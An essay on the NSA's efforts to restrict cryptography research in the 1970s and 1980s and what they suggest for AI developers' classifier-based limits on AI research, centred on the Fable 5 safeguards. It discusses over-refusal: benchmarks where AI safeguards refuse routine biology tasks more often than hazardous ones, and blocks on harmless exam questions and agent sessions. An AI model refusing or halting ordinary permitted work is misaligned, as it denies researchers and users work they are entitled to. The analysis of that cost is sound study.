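In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference with papers on cryptography. Meyer warned that publishing them without a licence could violate weapons export rules. The letter gave only a home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. It was reasonable to suspect that the agency had sent the letter, since it was considering the same idea at the time, but according to the NSA's declassified internal history, Meyer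 acted alone.

The letter changed what people did even though nobody enforced it. Stanford's lawyer concluded that Hellman could legally publish, but added that if a court disagreed, "we can't go to jail for you". The lawyer also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because the university might find it harder to pay for their defence. In October the students stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not say.

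The following May, the Justice Department advised the White House that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to ideas developed by private researchers. The department thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. A House committee made the opinion public in 1980. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, disagreed with it, and the rules were still in force when Bernstein and Junger challenged them in the 1990s.

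The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the NSA a stronger legal tool. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies, and if an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether such an order was appropriate, although the armed services' patent board and its predecessor had requested more than 41,000 of them in 40 years. Most covered work by the government or its contractors. An outside inventor could claim compensation but seldom got it quickly.

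On April 21, 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering a device for encrypting computer data. Violating the order could mean two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. He first heard about it by telephone, with several students within earshot. He was supposed to name everyone who had received his technical report, but the department's secretary might have sent it to anybody who asked.

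Around the same time, Carl Nicolai and two fellow inventors in Seattle received an order covering a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Newspapers reported on both cases. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

Inman told Congress that the system had let a middle-level employee say no to Davida. In Nicolai's case, the NSA's experts were split, and Inman had to make a snap decision. He conceded that the dispute had helped advertise the scrambler, since customers could infer that anything the NSA wanted to suppress was worth buying. He also said that a secrecy order would not have been an issue if Davida had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. The law therefore did not cover inventors who published without applying for a patent.

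Reviewing grant proposals gave the NSA a chance to intervene before anyone had done the research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the academic work, agreed in 1977 to let the NSA comment on proposals. The NSF kept the final decision and would not accept objections without reasons. This kind of review depends on reviewers knowing which projects will matter. The NSA had already approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, because the proposal was so general that, as the NSA's historian later complained, "the Agency did not spot the threat".

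In the summer of 1980 Inman told the NSF that publishing the results of new projects by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding. Adleman protested, fearing that the work would be classified. The NSF awarded the grant that December on condition that Adleman let it see any results that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same condition in Rivest's grant, and Rivest did not get the money until September 1981, after MIT and the NSF had negotiated milder wording.

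### Inman's appeal to the universities

After the Meyer letter, senior NSA staff gave Inman three options: do nothing, ask Congress for a new law, or seek voluntary cooperation. Some of the agency's codebreakers favoured doing nothing, because any public argument would prompt foreign governments to buy better coding machines. Inman tried legislation first. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could restrict sensitive information about codes for up to five years, with prison for those who disobeyed. The bill made no progress because both Congress and President Carter's staff wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over technology.

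Inman had also visited the University of California at Berkeley. For an hour the meeting was, in his words, "a dialogue of the deaf". Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked the faculty what they would do if the admiral was telling the truth about the danger. The conversation turned to possible compromises, and the faculty asked for an intermediary that both sides could trust.

In early 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He said that uncontrolled publication about codes posed serious dangers, but that the government might have to allow a free exchange of technology and step in only in the most difficult cases.

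### How the review worked

The American Council on Education, a university association, agreed to act as the intermediary. It set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. The nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. Davida and Hellman took part.

The group proposed a trial that would work as follows:

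1. The NSA would consult the relevant technical societies, decide which subjects to cover, and invite authors to submit their manuscripts.
2. An author would send a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA would return it "promptly" and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any changes, cuts or delay it wanted. The scheme set no fixed deadline, unlike Adleman's grant.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the President's science adviser the other three.
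5. The author and the journal could still publish, whatever the NSA or the committee advised.

The group had considered making review compulsory but decided against it, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. Its members had neither sought nor received security clearances, so they largely had to trust that the danger was real, which the House committee criticised. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a request than with an order.

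Everyone in the group accepted the plan except Davida, who opposed any restraint. In a minority report, he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real coding systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

The NSA's lecturer conceded much of Davida's first point. Computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers, often deals with problems very similar to those that make a good code secure. AI developers have the same trouble separating safety research from capabilities research. Davida's fear of compulsion was reasonable, since Inman had already sought a law, but Congress never passed one.

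### What happened to the papers

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the scheme. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended. The NSA's historian recorded that reviewers asked for very few changes, most of them easy to make. In one case the agency helped Shamir get a secrecy order on a patent application lifted, and Shamir thanked it. The NSA also began funding unclassified research in cryptography, and Hellman was one of the first to apply.

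Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the scheme a failure that researchers had "all but officially ignored", a phrase taken from a 1982 book by the journalist James Bamford. The numbers don't support such a harsh verdict. Cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share, although MIT had already been routinely sending its papers to the NSA. But Pierce was right that a voluntary scheme could not guarantee that the NSA would see everything. At least one scientist also turned down an NSF grant for fear that the agency would gain control of the research.

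The NSA also worried that review might not stop a "blockbuster" paper, one so far ahead of existing knowledge that its publication alone would do serious damage. Authors sent their work to the journal and the agency at the same time, so other people would already have copies by the time the NSA objected.

Something close to this happened in 1989. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast ways to encrypt data in software. Xerox showed it to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, complied. But a reviewer who already had a copy gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer who later helped found EFF. Gilmore had never agreed to the review scheme, and he posted the paper on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

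Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. In 1982, Wallerstein had listed the conditions that made it workable. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and few of their papers caused any problem. The NSA also used cryptography itself and understood the papers. Once banks and software companies began hiring cryptographers, there were too many authors for the review to work, and many of them had never met anyone from the NSA.

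### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The government also wanted to control research outside cryptography. In August 1982, officials threatened to enforce export rules and forced the withdrawal of more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. By then, the National Academy of Sciences had asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the conflict between open science and national security.

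The panel reported later that year. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), it concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken the country's technology enough to harm its security. It accepted limited restrictions on unclassified university research only where a technology met all of four criteria:

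- The technology was developing rapidly, and little time passed between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both military and civilian uses and the research concerned methods of production.
- Passing it to the Soviet Union would bring a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any friendly countries that could supply it had equally secure controls.

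These criteria are useful for judging restrictions on AI, even with China in place of the Soviet Union. Research on frontier models easily meets the requirement about speed, and some of it probably meets those about military use. But it mostly fails the last one, because Chinese developers publish their own methods and release models that are only months behind. By the panel's reasoning, the existence of other suppliers would alone rule out restricting university work. The criterion is strict, since a delay of a few months doesn't count in favor of a restriction, but it prevents officials from burdening researchers to protect something a rival can already get.

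In September 1985 President Reagan signed NSDD-189, which set a policy that the results of fundamental research, the basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over such work at universities and laboratories with federal funding, the government should classify it. An agency could no longer rely on a vague duty to consult, and had to decide whether a project was secret enough to justify the trouble of classifying it. The directive left existing laws in place, including the export laws that Meyer had cited. It also barely addresses research inside a company like OpenAI, which funds its own work and keeps much of it private.

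### Whether the review protected anything

The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Outsiders can't tell how many it would have lost access to without the review, but Inman later said that open cryptography had done less harm than he feared. Good systems became available, but for years hardly anyone except governments wanted them. The NSA's lecturer had noticed in 1981 that there was still no rush to buy equipment based on the government's own published standard. Low demand probably protected the agency's work more than the review did.

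It is hard to find an important result that the scheme delayed. Diffie, Hellman and the RSA team had published before it existed, and Merkle's paper came out anyway. Earlier secrecy orders had delayed Davida for about two months and Nicolai for almost six. Keeping government research secret also caused little delay. British government cryptographers invented public-key methods in the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997, but the Americans found them independently within a few years. This record would not include people who avoided the field, so the scheme may have harmed research more than these cases suggest.

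The benefits of publication are much easier to see. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's own history centre, Bomgardner calls the ideas in Diffie and Hellman's paper the foundation of most security protocols in regular use. The agency put Diffie in its Hall of Honor in 2020. By the late 1990s it was supporting looser export controls on encryption, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Inman has changed his mind too. Asked in 2014 what he would do differently, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could supply encryption to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm weak commercial security can cause.

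The NSA knew more about codes than anyone, but it misjudged the field's most important idea. In 1981 its lecturer listed practical drawbacks of public-key cryptography, such as very long keys and difficulty knowing who had sent a message, and was "not yet prepared" to call it a wave of the future. A reviewer that can misjudge both a paper's danger and its value will struggle to weigh them against each other. AI developers deciding which research to restrict probably know less about where their field is going than the NSA knew about codes.

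Hellman does not treat the outcome as proof that researchers should always publish. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that during the dispute he had gone with his ego instead of asking what was right, and he vowed never to make a decision that way again. He said he would still have done most of what he did, but that the invention "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

### What would work for requests to an AI model

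Researchers cooperated with the NSA's review partly because it restricted them very little. They kept the right to publish, the agency seldom objected, and they could appeal to a committee on which it held only a minority of seats. The invitation also came through their own professional societies, after Inman had spent two years talking to them.

Earlier American schemes suggest that clear limits also matter. Pierce describes two voluntary systems that largely failed, one for the press in the First World War and one in the 1950s for businesses that sent technical data abroad. Compliance was much better in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code specifying the types of military information to withhold. The war no doubt made people more willing to help, but the press system in the First World War had largely failed too.

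An AI developer could copy several of these features. It could publish a narrow description of the restricted work, give a reason when it blocks a request, and let users appeal to a panel that its staff do not control. The reaction to Fable 5 suggests that such features matter more than the number of objections. The NSA objected to about 4% of the papers it saw, and the cryptographers accepted this. Anthropic expected to affect 0.03% of its traffic and had to apologise within about a day. The cryptographers knew when the NSA had objected and could overrule it, while Anthropic's customers could not tell when the company had intervened and could not overrule it.

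The NSA also made the mistake of privately weakening the Data Encryption Standard, a method for protecting banking and other unclassified data that it worked on with IBM in the 1970s. The NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 binary digits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each digit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker could try every 56-digit key 256 times faster than every 64-digit key. In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". Many academics suspected something worse, a hidden trapdoor that would let the agency read everything. In the secret lecture two years later, the instructor said the NSA still knew no way to break the system except by trying every key. But the agency would not discuss what it had done, so outsiders had no reason to believe its denial.

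Other parts of the scheme would not transfer well to AI. The NSA's staff could read 46 papers carefully, but no staff could read millions of requests, so a developer has to rely on classifiers or examine whole projects. A paper can wait a few weeks, but an engineer whose training run has crashed needs an answer the same day. The NSA also did not compete with the cryptographers for customers or scientific credit, whereas a laboratory that sends its research plans to Anthropic for approval is showing them to a company that could use them.

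The biggest difference is whom the restriction is meant to stop. The NSA worried about foreign governments reading the papers, and the cryptographers were mostly Americans who did not want to help those governments, so they could choose to cooperate. Anthropic's restriction on AI development is aimed at the people making the requests. A rival trying to catch up has no reason to submit its project for review and would overrule the answer if it could. Voluntary review can still help people the developer does not want to slow down, such as university groups and outside safety researchers, who could describe a project in advance in return for fewer blocked requests.

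## What restrictions cost legitimate research

Even a well-aimed restriction on research affects people it isn't meant to stop. It can block their work by mistake, or lead them to avoid a project because they expect trouble, which lawyers call a chilling effect. It can also deprive other researchers of results they would have built on, and keep outsiders from finding errors. Blocked requests are fairly easy to count, but the other losses leave little record because nobody keeps a list of the studies that people decided not to start. The best measurements of these losses involve restrictions much older than today's AI models.

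### Secret patents in the Second World War

The secrecy orders that George Davida and Carl Nicolai received in 1978 had a much larger wartime predecessor. From 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent for as long as it thought necessary. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports more than 11,000 such orders, on roughly one in every 25 applications, covering radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other fields. A recommendation from any one of the four government agencies that reviewed applications was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it early, and inventors could not appeal. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on November 30, 1945.

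That mass release made it possible to separate the effect of secrecy from the importance of the inventions. Officials tended to pick significant inventions, which later patents cited more than usual, so a direct comparison with open patents would make secrecy look beneficial. However, secrecy delayed patents on applications from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years but hardly delayed those from 1945. If secrecy held back later inventors, then relative to open patents of the same type and year, the early secret patents should do worse than the late ones.

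Secrecy delayed follow-on invention, though only among inventors without government research contracts. Later inventors were nearly 15% more likely to build on a secret patent filed in 1945 than on one filed in 1940, which stayed secret for longer, judging by whether any later patent cited it. The difference came from follow-on inventions filed three or four years after the original and then faded, which Gross interprets as a "lost generation" of follow-on work. Other inventors eventually used the ideas, but they started late.

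The larger the share of a firm's wartime applications in a field that became secret, the less likely the firm was to patent in that field again. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was concentrated among small firms and those without government contracts. It's unclear from patent records whether these firms stopped inventing in the field or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks many did change their research, because patenting fell less among large firms, which can more easily rely on trade secrets.

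To see whether secrecy also kept products off the market, Gross searched five editions of the catalogue of Du Pont, a chemical company, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were there in 1944 or 1946, but the difference was gone by 1949. The search covered only one company, and others may have sold products that did the same job.

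The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. New technical words from secret patents were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped in both patents and books. The harm was mostly delay, and some firms never came back.

Gross mentions a 2020 study by de Rassenfosse and colleagues that used modern secrecy orders to argue for disclosing patents. Some legal scholars are more sceptical, because inventors have reasons to avoid reading patents and to reveal little in their own. But the wartime orders banned every kind of disclosure, so they could do harm even if nobody learns much from patents.

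Withholding an AI model's help is milder in this respect because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing. It delays follow-on discoveries only when it slows work that others would have used.

### Anthrax, Ebola and the price of compliance

In 2001 and 2002, Congress passed two laws that tightened the rules on "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared the scientific literature on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a control.

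The field grew after 2002. More researchers published more papers, newcomers arrived faster, and more organisations worked together. Research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, although some people had expected it to. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) adds that there was no mass exodus of American scientists and that the US Army began to collaborate much more.

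But each paper cost two to five times as much as before. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that anthrax research produced an average of 17 papers per million dollars before 2002 and three afterwards. The cost per paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000.

Researchers Casman interviewed blamed the paperwork and the required spending on guards, cameras and walls. Some said their work took twice as long. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same lab. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that getting clearance for the highest-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to enter a lower-security one for training.

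The rules probably don't explain the whole increase. Funding rose sharply in the same period, and a sudden rise in funding often pays for buildings and new staff before it produces papers. The interviews show that compliance took time and money, but not how much of the increase it caused. The evidence on researchers leaving is a little stronger, because author turnover rose in select-agent research but not in research on the control bacterium.

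The evidence on foreign collaboration is mixed. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited it, but Dias and colleagues found that joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola. Such papers became rarer only for anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. This is surprising, since that work was the least dangerous, but people may have avoided any project related to what the rules covered, even if the rules hardly applied to it.

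*Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (Berger, 2018), the main follow-up, collects accounts from people and institutions working under the select-agent rules and a related policy on dual-use research. Besides time and money, it considers indirect losses such as abandoned projects, lost training and institutions losing the ability to do this research at all. These case studies support the idea that the rules had hidden costs, but they can't confirm the two- to fivefold figure.

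### Biology requests that AI models refuse

The best measurements of how often AI safeguards block legitimate work also come from biology. These figures apply to AI research only by analogy, because its classifiers and vocabulary are different.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each combination attempted 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard, three times each. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

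Two of the tasks show how this can happen. One was a routine request for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which is how a researcher might start developing an antivenom. The other was a hazardous request for help producing a protein that it did not describe. The model had to open the attached file and analyse the sequence to discover that the protein was a toxin. A filter that looks for alarming words is more likely to block the antivenom request than the hazardous one.

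The results fit that explanation. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), as if the same surface features triggered both. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model processed the task. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues included many tasks that resemble dangerous work, so the 74% is not a rate for biology in general. They don't claim that a model should accept all of these tasks. They also work largely for biotechnology companies that would benefit from looser filters. In May 2026, one of them, Patrick Boyle, described using frontier AI for bioengineering as a daily experience "of frustration", according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.

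The tests did not include Fable 5, but they did include Opus 4.8, which took over Fable 5's flagged requests in June. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest tested, so a biologist whom Fable 5 sent to Opus 4.8 could well have been refused again.

A low refusal rate isn't always a good sign either. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 frontier models on biology prompts, argues that ranking models by refusal rate alone is misleading. It uses Youden's *J*, which here is the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. Suppose two models each refuse 60% of risky requests, but one refuses 70% of harmless requests and the other refuses 10%. The first scores −0.1, which is worse than refusing at random, and the second scores 0.5.

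*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, unsigned test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none in computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With 15 questions per subject the percentages are rough, but the mistakes were clearly concentrated around one sensitive field, biology. The question "What is protein?" also triggered a downgrade for a journalist at Understanding AI.

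Anthropic had expected this, since it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Biology blocks fell by about 85% that August, after the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and outside experts and retrained it. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

If so, roughly 85% of the earlier biology flags were on requests Anthropic was willing to allow. The company could therefore remove most of the mistakes in about two months, once it could see them and users were complaining. But the improvement mainly helped people asking about health or studying biology. Professional biologists whose work is dual-use still get the fallback model, as Anthropic intends.

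### Which AI research a classifier would catch

Nobody has published a false-positive rate for safeguards that flag AI research. Anthropic's withdrawn estimate of 0.03% of traffic did not separate correct flags from mistakes, and the biology tests of Fable 5 included no questions about training models. There are a few anecdotes. In one, a user lost access to Fable 5 while checking doubtful mathematics in a machine learning paper. Another user reported in June that a discussion of AI honesty and classifier design had triggered a fallback.

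AI research is probably harder to classify than biology, because safety and capabilities researchers often ask for the same code, whereas a biology classifier can at least look for particular pathogens and toxins. Anthropic's examples of restricted work are pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, and chip design. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that much safety research is close to this restricted work, including attempts to make models safer during pretraining. Three kinds of project show where a classifier might go wrong.

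Suppose a university group trains small language models to learn whether removing certain texts from the training data makes a model less deceptive. It needs code to filter text, feed it to the model and restart the run after a crash. That is a pretraining pipeline, the first item on Anthropic's list, so a cautious classifier would probably flag it. Anthropic could exempt small runs, since the group may have eight chips where a frontier lab has tens of thousands. Labs also test ideas on small models, so the exemption would help some of the developers Anthropic wants to slow down. But those developers would still have to do the large-scale engineering without Fable 5, which is where restricting labour has the most effect.

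Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. They might ask for code that records a finished model's internal activity and sorts it into recognisable patterns. Nothing on Anthropic's list matches this, so most of these requests should be allowed. Requests are more likely to be restricted when researchers study how the patterns form during training, or work with a model so large that they have to spread it over many chips. Exempting interpretability also has a drawback, because developers who understand their models better may find ways to make them more capable.

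Replication is the hardest case. If a lab reports that a new training method makes its models more honest, an outside team can check this only by rebuilding and running the method. A rival trying to copy it would ask for the same help. A classifier that blocked the rival would almost certainly block the outside team too, unless it had information about who was asking.

Restrictions would also let errors survive, most directly by blocking replication. Outside checks do find mistakes in this field. METR found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey, but only because Anthropic had agreed to a review, and a group that just distrusts a published result has no such agreement. Nobody has shown that the restriction on Fable 5 let an error through, and the user with the doubtful paper still got good help from Opus 4.8.

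### Stated fears and measured losses

Most of what researchers said about the restriction dates from the first day or so, while it was still hidden. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many of the author's friends who do safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and they were "extremely hesitant" to use Fable 5 at all. This is a chilling effect, since they were avoiding the model without knowing of any response that the safeguard had weakened.

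Academics worried mainly about measurement. According to Understanding AI, critics feared that researchers could no longer benchmark the model or use it for AI research in the public interest. A hidden safeguard could have spoiled such tests, because a poor score might have reflected the safeguard rather than the model. When the fallback to another model is visible, a tester can at least see which answers came from that model and report them separately.

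Open-model developers said they would rely less on Anthropic, but did not say they would do less research. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the restriction had given peers who build open models a shared motivation, and that they needed models they could trust, modify and control. If they act on this, the restriction may speed up some of the developers who are hardest to restrict. Goldman reported that Behnam Neyshabur told followers that concentrating such capabilities in a few companies "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress".

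None of these statements measures a loss. People who are angry on the day of an announcement may go back to using the model within a week, especially after the company backs down. No published survey shows how many safety researchers stopped using Fable 5, and no study compares their output before and after June. The lack of data doesn't mean the loss was small, since it took decades for anyone to measure the harm done by the wartime secrecy orders.

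The hidden safeguard may also have kept causing confusion after Anthropic replaced it. More than five months later, on November 27, 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* still described the controls as undisclosed to users. A researcher who relied on that article might avoid Fable 5 because of a policy that no longer exists.

### What a fallback model can replace

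Defenders of the restriction can fairly reply that it does much less harm than a secrecy order. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback of any kind, and a flagged request still goes to a strong model, which for a time after July was about as good at AI research as Fable 5. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" but hoped the company would tune them. It has since done so for biology.

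Sessions are a poor unit for judging the burden on researchers, however, because most have nothing to do with restricted subjects. As in the base-rate example, the false flags would fall mainly on a few groups. An agent also needs every step of a long task to work. Constantin mentions user reports that harmless biology requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through. According to the unsigned test, a single blocked request can halt a whole team of agents.

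How much is lost by falling back to another model also depends on the task. A programmer commenting on the *Thoughts* essay had asked Fable 5 about a tool for classifying bugs. The question triggered a cybersecurity flag, and the fallback model, Opus, could not identify the tool. In a new conversation, Fable 5 interpreted the request correctly at once, helped build the tool, and found many bugs in a 200,000-line project. METR's pilot experiment, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, measures the possible loss more carefully. A safety team that the classifier flagged every day might lose a substantial part of its speed, though less than that experiment suggests, because the actual fallback models are newer than Opus 4.6.

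### Who trusted access leaves out

Developers can reduce these losses through trusted access, which lifts restrictions for people they have vetted. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards. Vetting suits cases like replication, where the request looks the same whoever sends it and only the sender's identity and purpose can determine whether the model should help.

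The wartime patent system similarly let government contractors ask for permission to share a secret invention with "reliable and responsible persons", especially military suppliers. Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on citations to contractors' patents. Contractors differed from other inventors in many ways, so the permission to share may not be the reason. But this is what one would expect if vetting protected people inside the system from the harms of secrecy and left everyone else exposed to them.

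Students are the easiest to exclude because they often have no publications, no employer to vouch for them and no budget for paperwork. Their projects may last only three months, and a vetting process as slow as the one in Hensley's laboratory would take longer than that. A programme for "professionals" may not accept them, and one for life sciences doesn't help a student who trains language models. Some of the harm from excluding students would come a few years later, when they would otherwise be doing safety research.

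Small groups have more standing than students but still lack the compliance staff of a large university or company. Small firms did worst under the wartime orders. The select-agent rules are more encouraging, since Dias and colleagues found that work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But the government was spending heavily on the field at the time, and laboratories could use some of their research money to pay for compliance. An independent safety researcher with a small grant has no such funding to draw on. It would help if a university or an established research group could vouch for outsiders, and if a developer had to answer applications within a week or two.

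Researchers outside rich countries face further obstacles. A developer in San Francisco can easily check an application from Stanford, but may not know how to check one from a small institute in Lagos. Governments can make this worse with rules based on nationality, as the US government did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models. Researchers in poorer countries may also have good reasons for requests that look alarming elsewhere. After Nigeria's government called for work on vaccines against Lassa fever, a scientist there asked three AI models for help designing one. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide, but the Chinese model DeepSeek helped, and the scientist is now ready to test the design in the laboratory.

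The restriction hindered this scientist less because a substitute was available. But somebody with worse intentions could have switched to DeepSeek just as easily. The same is true of AI research, where a student whom Anthropic turns away can download Kimi and work with a model that is a few months behind. A well-funded rival can do that too, and hire engineers to make up the difference.

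## Who should decide

Letting vetted people past a filter means deciding who may do which research. The model, its developer, a government, several developers acting together, or an outside panel could make that decision. Which of them should make it depends on what information each has, what each would gain by refusing, who could overrule it, and how quickly it would correct a mistake.

| Decider | Knowledge | Possible gain from refusing | Who can overrule | Speed of correction |
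|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The task, but rarely who is asking | Probably little | Its developer | Minutes if a user can persuade it, otherwise the next retraining |
| Its developer | The model's abilities and how customers use it | Slower rivals | A government; customers can only leave | A day for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, two months for its biology filter |
| A government | Secret intelligence, but less about the models | Political advantage | Courts and legislators | 18 days for the order on Fable 5 |
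| Developers together | Most of what the field knows | Fewer newcomers | Courts and competition authorities | Slow if all must agree |
| An outside panel | Whatever the developer shows it | Little, if members have no stake | Depends on its charter | Depends on its deadlines |

A model has no shares or customers to protect, but its developer can retrain it, so leaving the decision to the model mostly means leaving it to the developer.

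### The developer's conflict of interest

Anthropic knows more than any outsider about what Claude can do, and it can change a classifier within days. But it competes with the people it restricts. Its own researchers use the unrestricted model and stronger unreleased ones, so the restriction slows its rivals but not its own work, even if Anthropic cares only about safety.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls the policy a "pulling up of the ladder" that makes it harder for other labs, academics and open-source developers to catch up. It also objects that a few people at one company moved AI research overnight into the same category as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Dean Ball, who had warned that the policy would make AI safety look like a cover for monopoly, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI.

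Others distrust the company's warnings more generally. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic raised the idea of a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Sceptics can read such warnings as a way to invite regulation of frontier AI while the company keeps racing to build it. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train".

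Anthropic's defence is that its rivals might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that stays ahead can start a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in it. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, but says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

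This defence could be correct, but Anthropic would have reason to believe it even if it were wrong. The cost of a policy to the company is better evidence of its motives. Turning away a tiny share of traffic from would-be competitors costs Anthropic very little and may even help it, so the restriction on Fable 5 is little evidence of whether the company is sincere. Delaying its own next model would be stronger evidence. Sincerity also doesn't make the company a good judge of which rivals are careless, because it still has a financial interest in the answer, and even an honest judge has to step aside from a case when she owns shares in one of the parties.

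### What competition law might say

American law treats a company that refuses to help its rivals very differently from a group of companies that agree to refuse. A company acting alone can mostly choose its customers. The main exception is for monopolists. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains and had stopped offering a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as close to the outer limit of liability. A rival suing Anthropic would first have to show that Anthropic has monopoly power, which is difficult while OpenAI sells a model about as good.

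European law is a little stricter with dominant companies. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, such a company generally had to supply a rival only if the rival could not do without the product, the refusal would probably eliminate competition, and the company had no good justification for refusing. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this test in a case about Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto. If a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be illegal even when rivals could manage without it. Claude might count as that kind of platform, but Anthropic would still have to be dominant, and it could argue that the restriction was necessary for security.

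One company's restriction slows others most when its model is far ahead of every substitute, which is also when a court is most likely to consider the company dominant. If a restriction is legally safe today, that is partly because others can switch to a close substitute, so the restriction does little to slow them.

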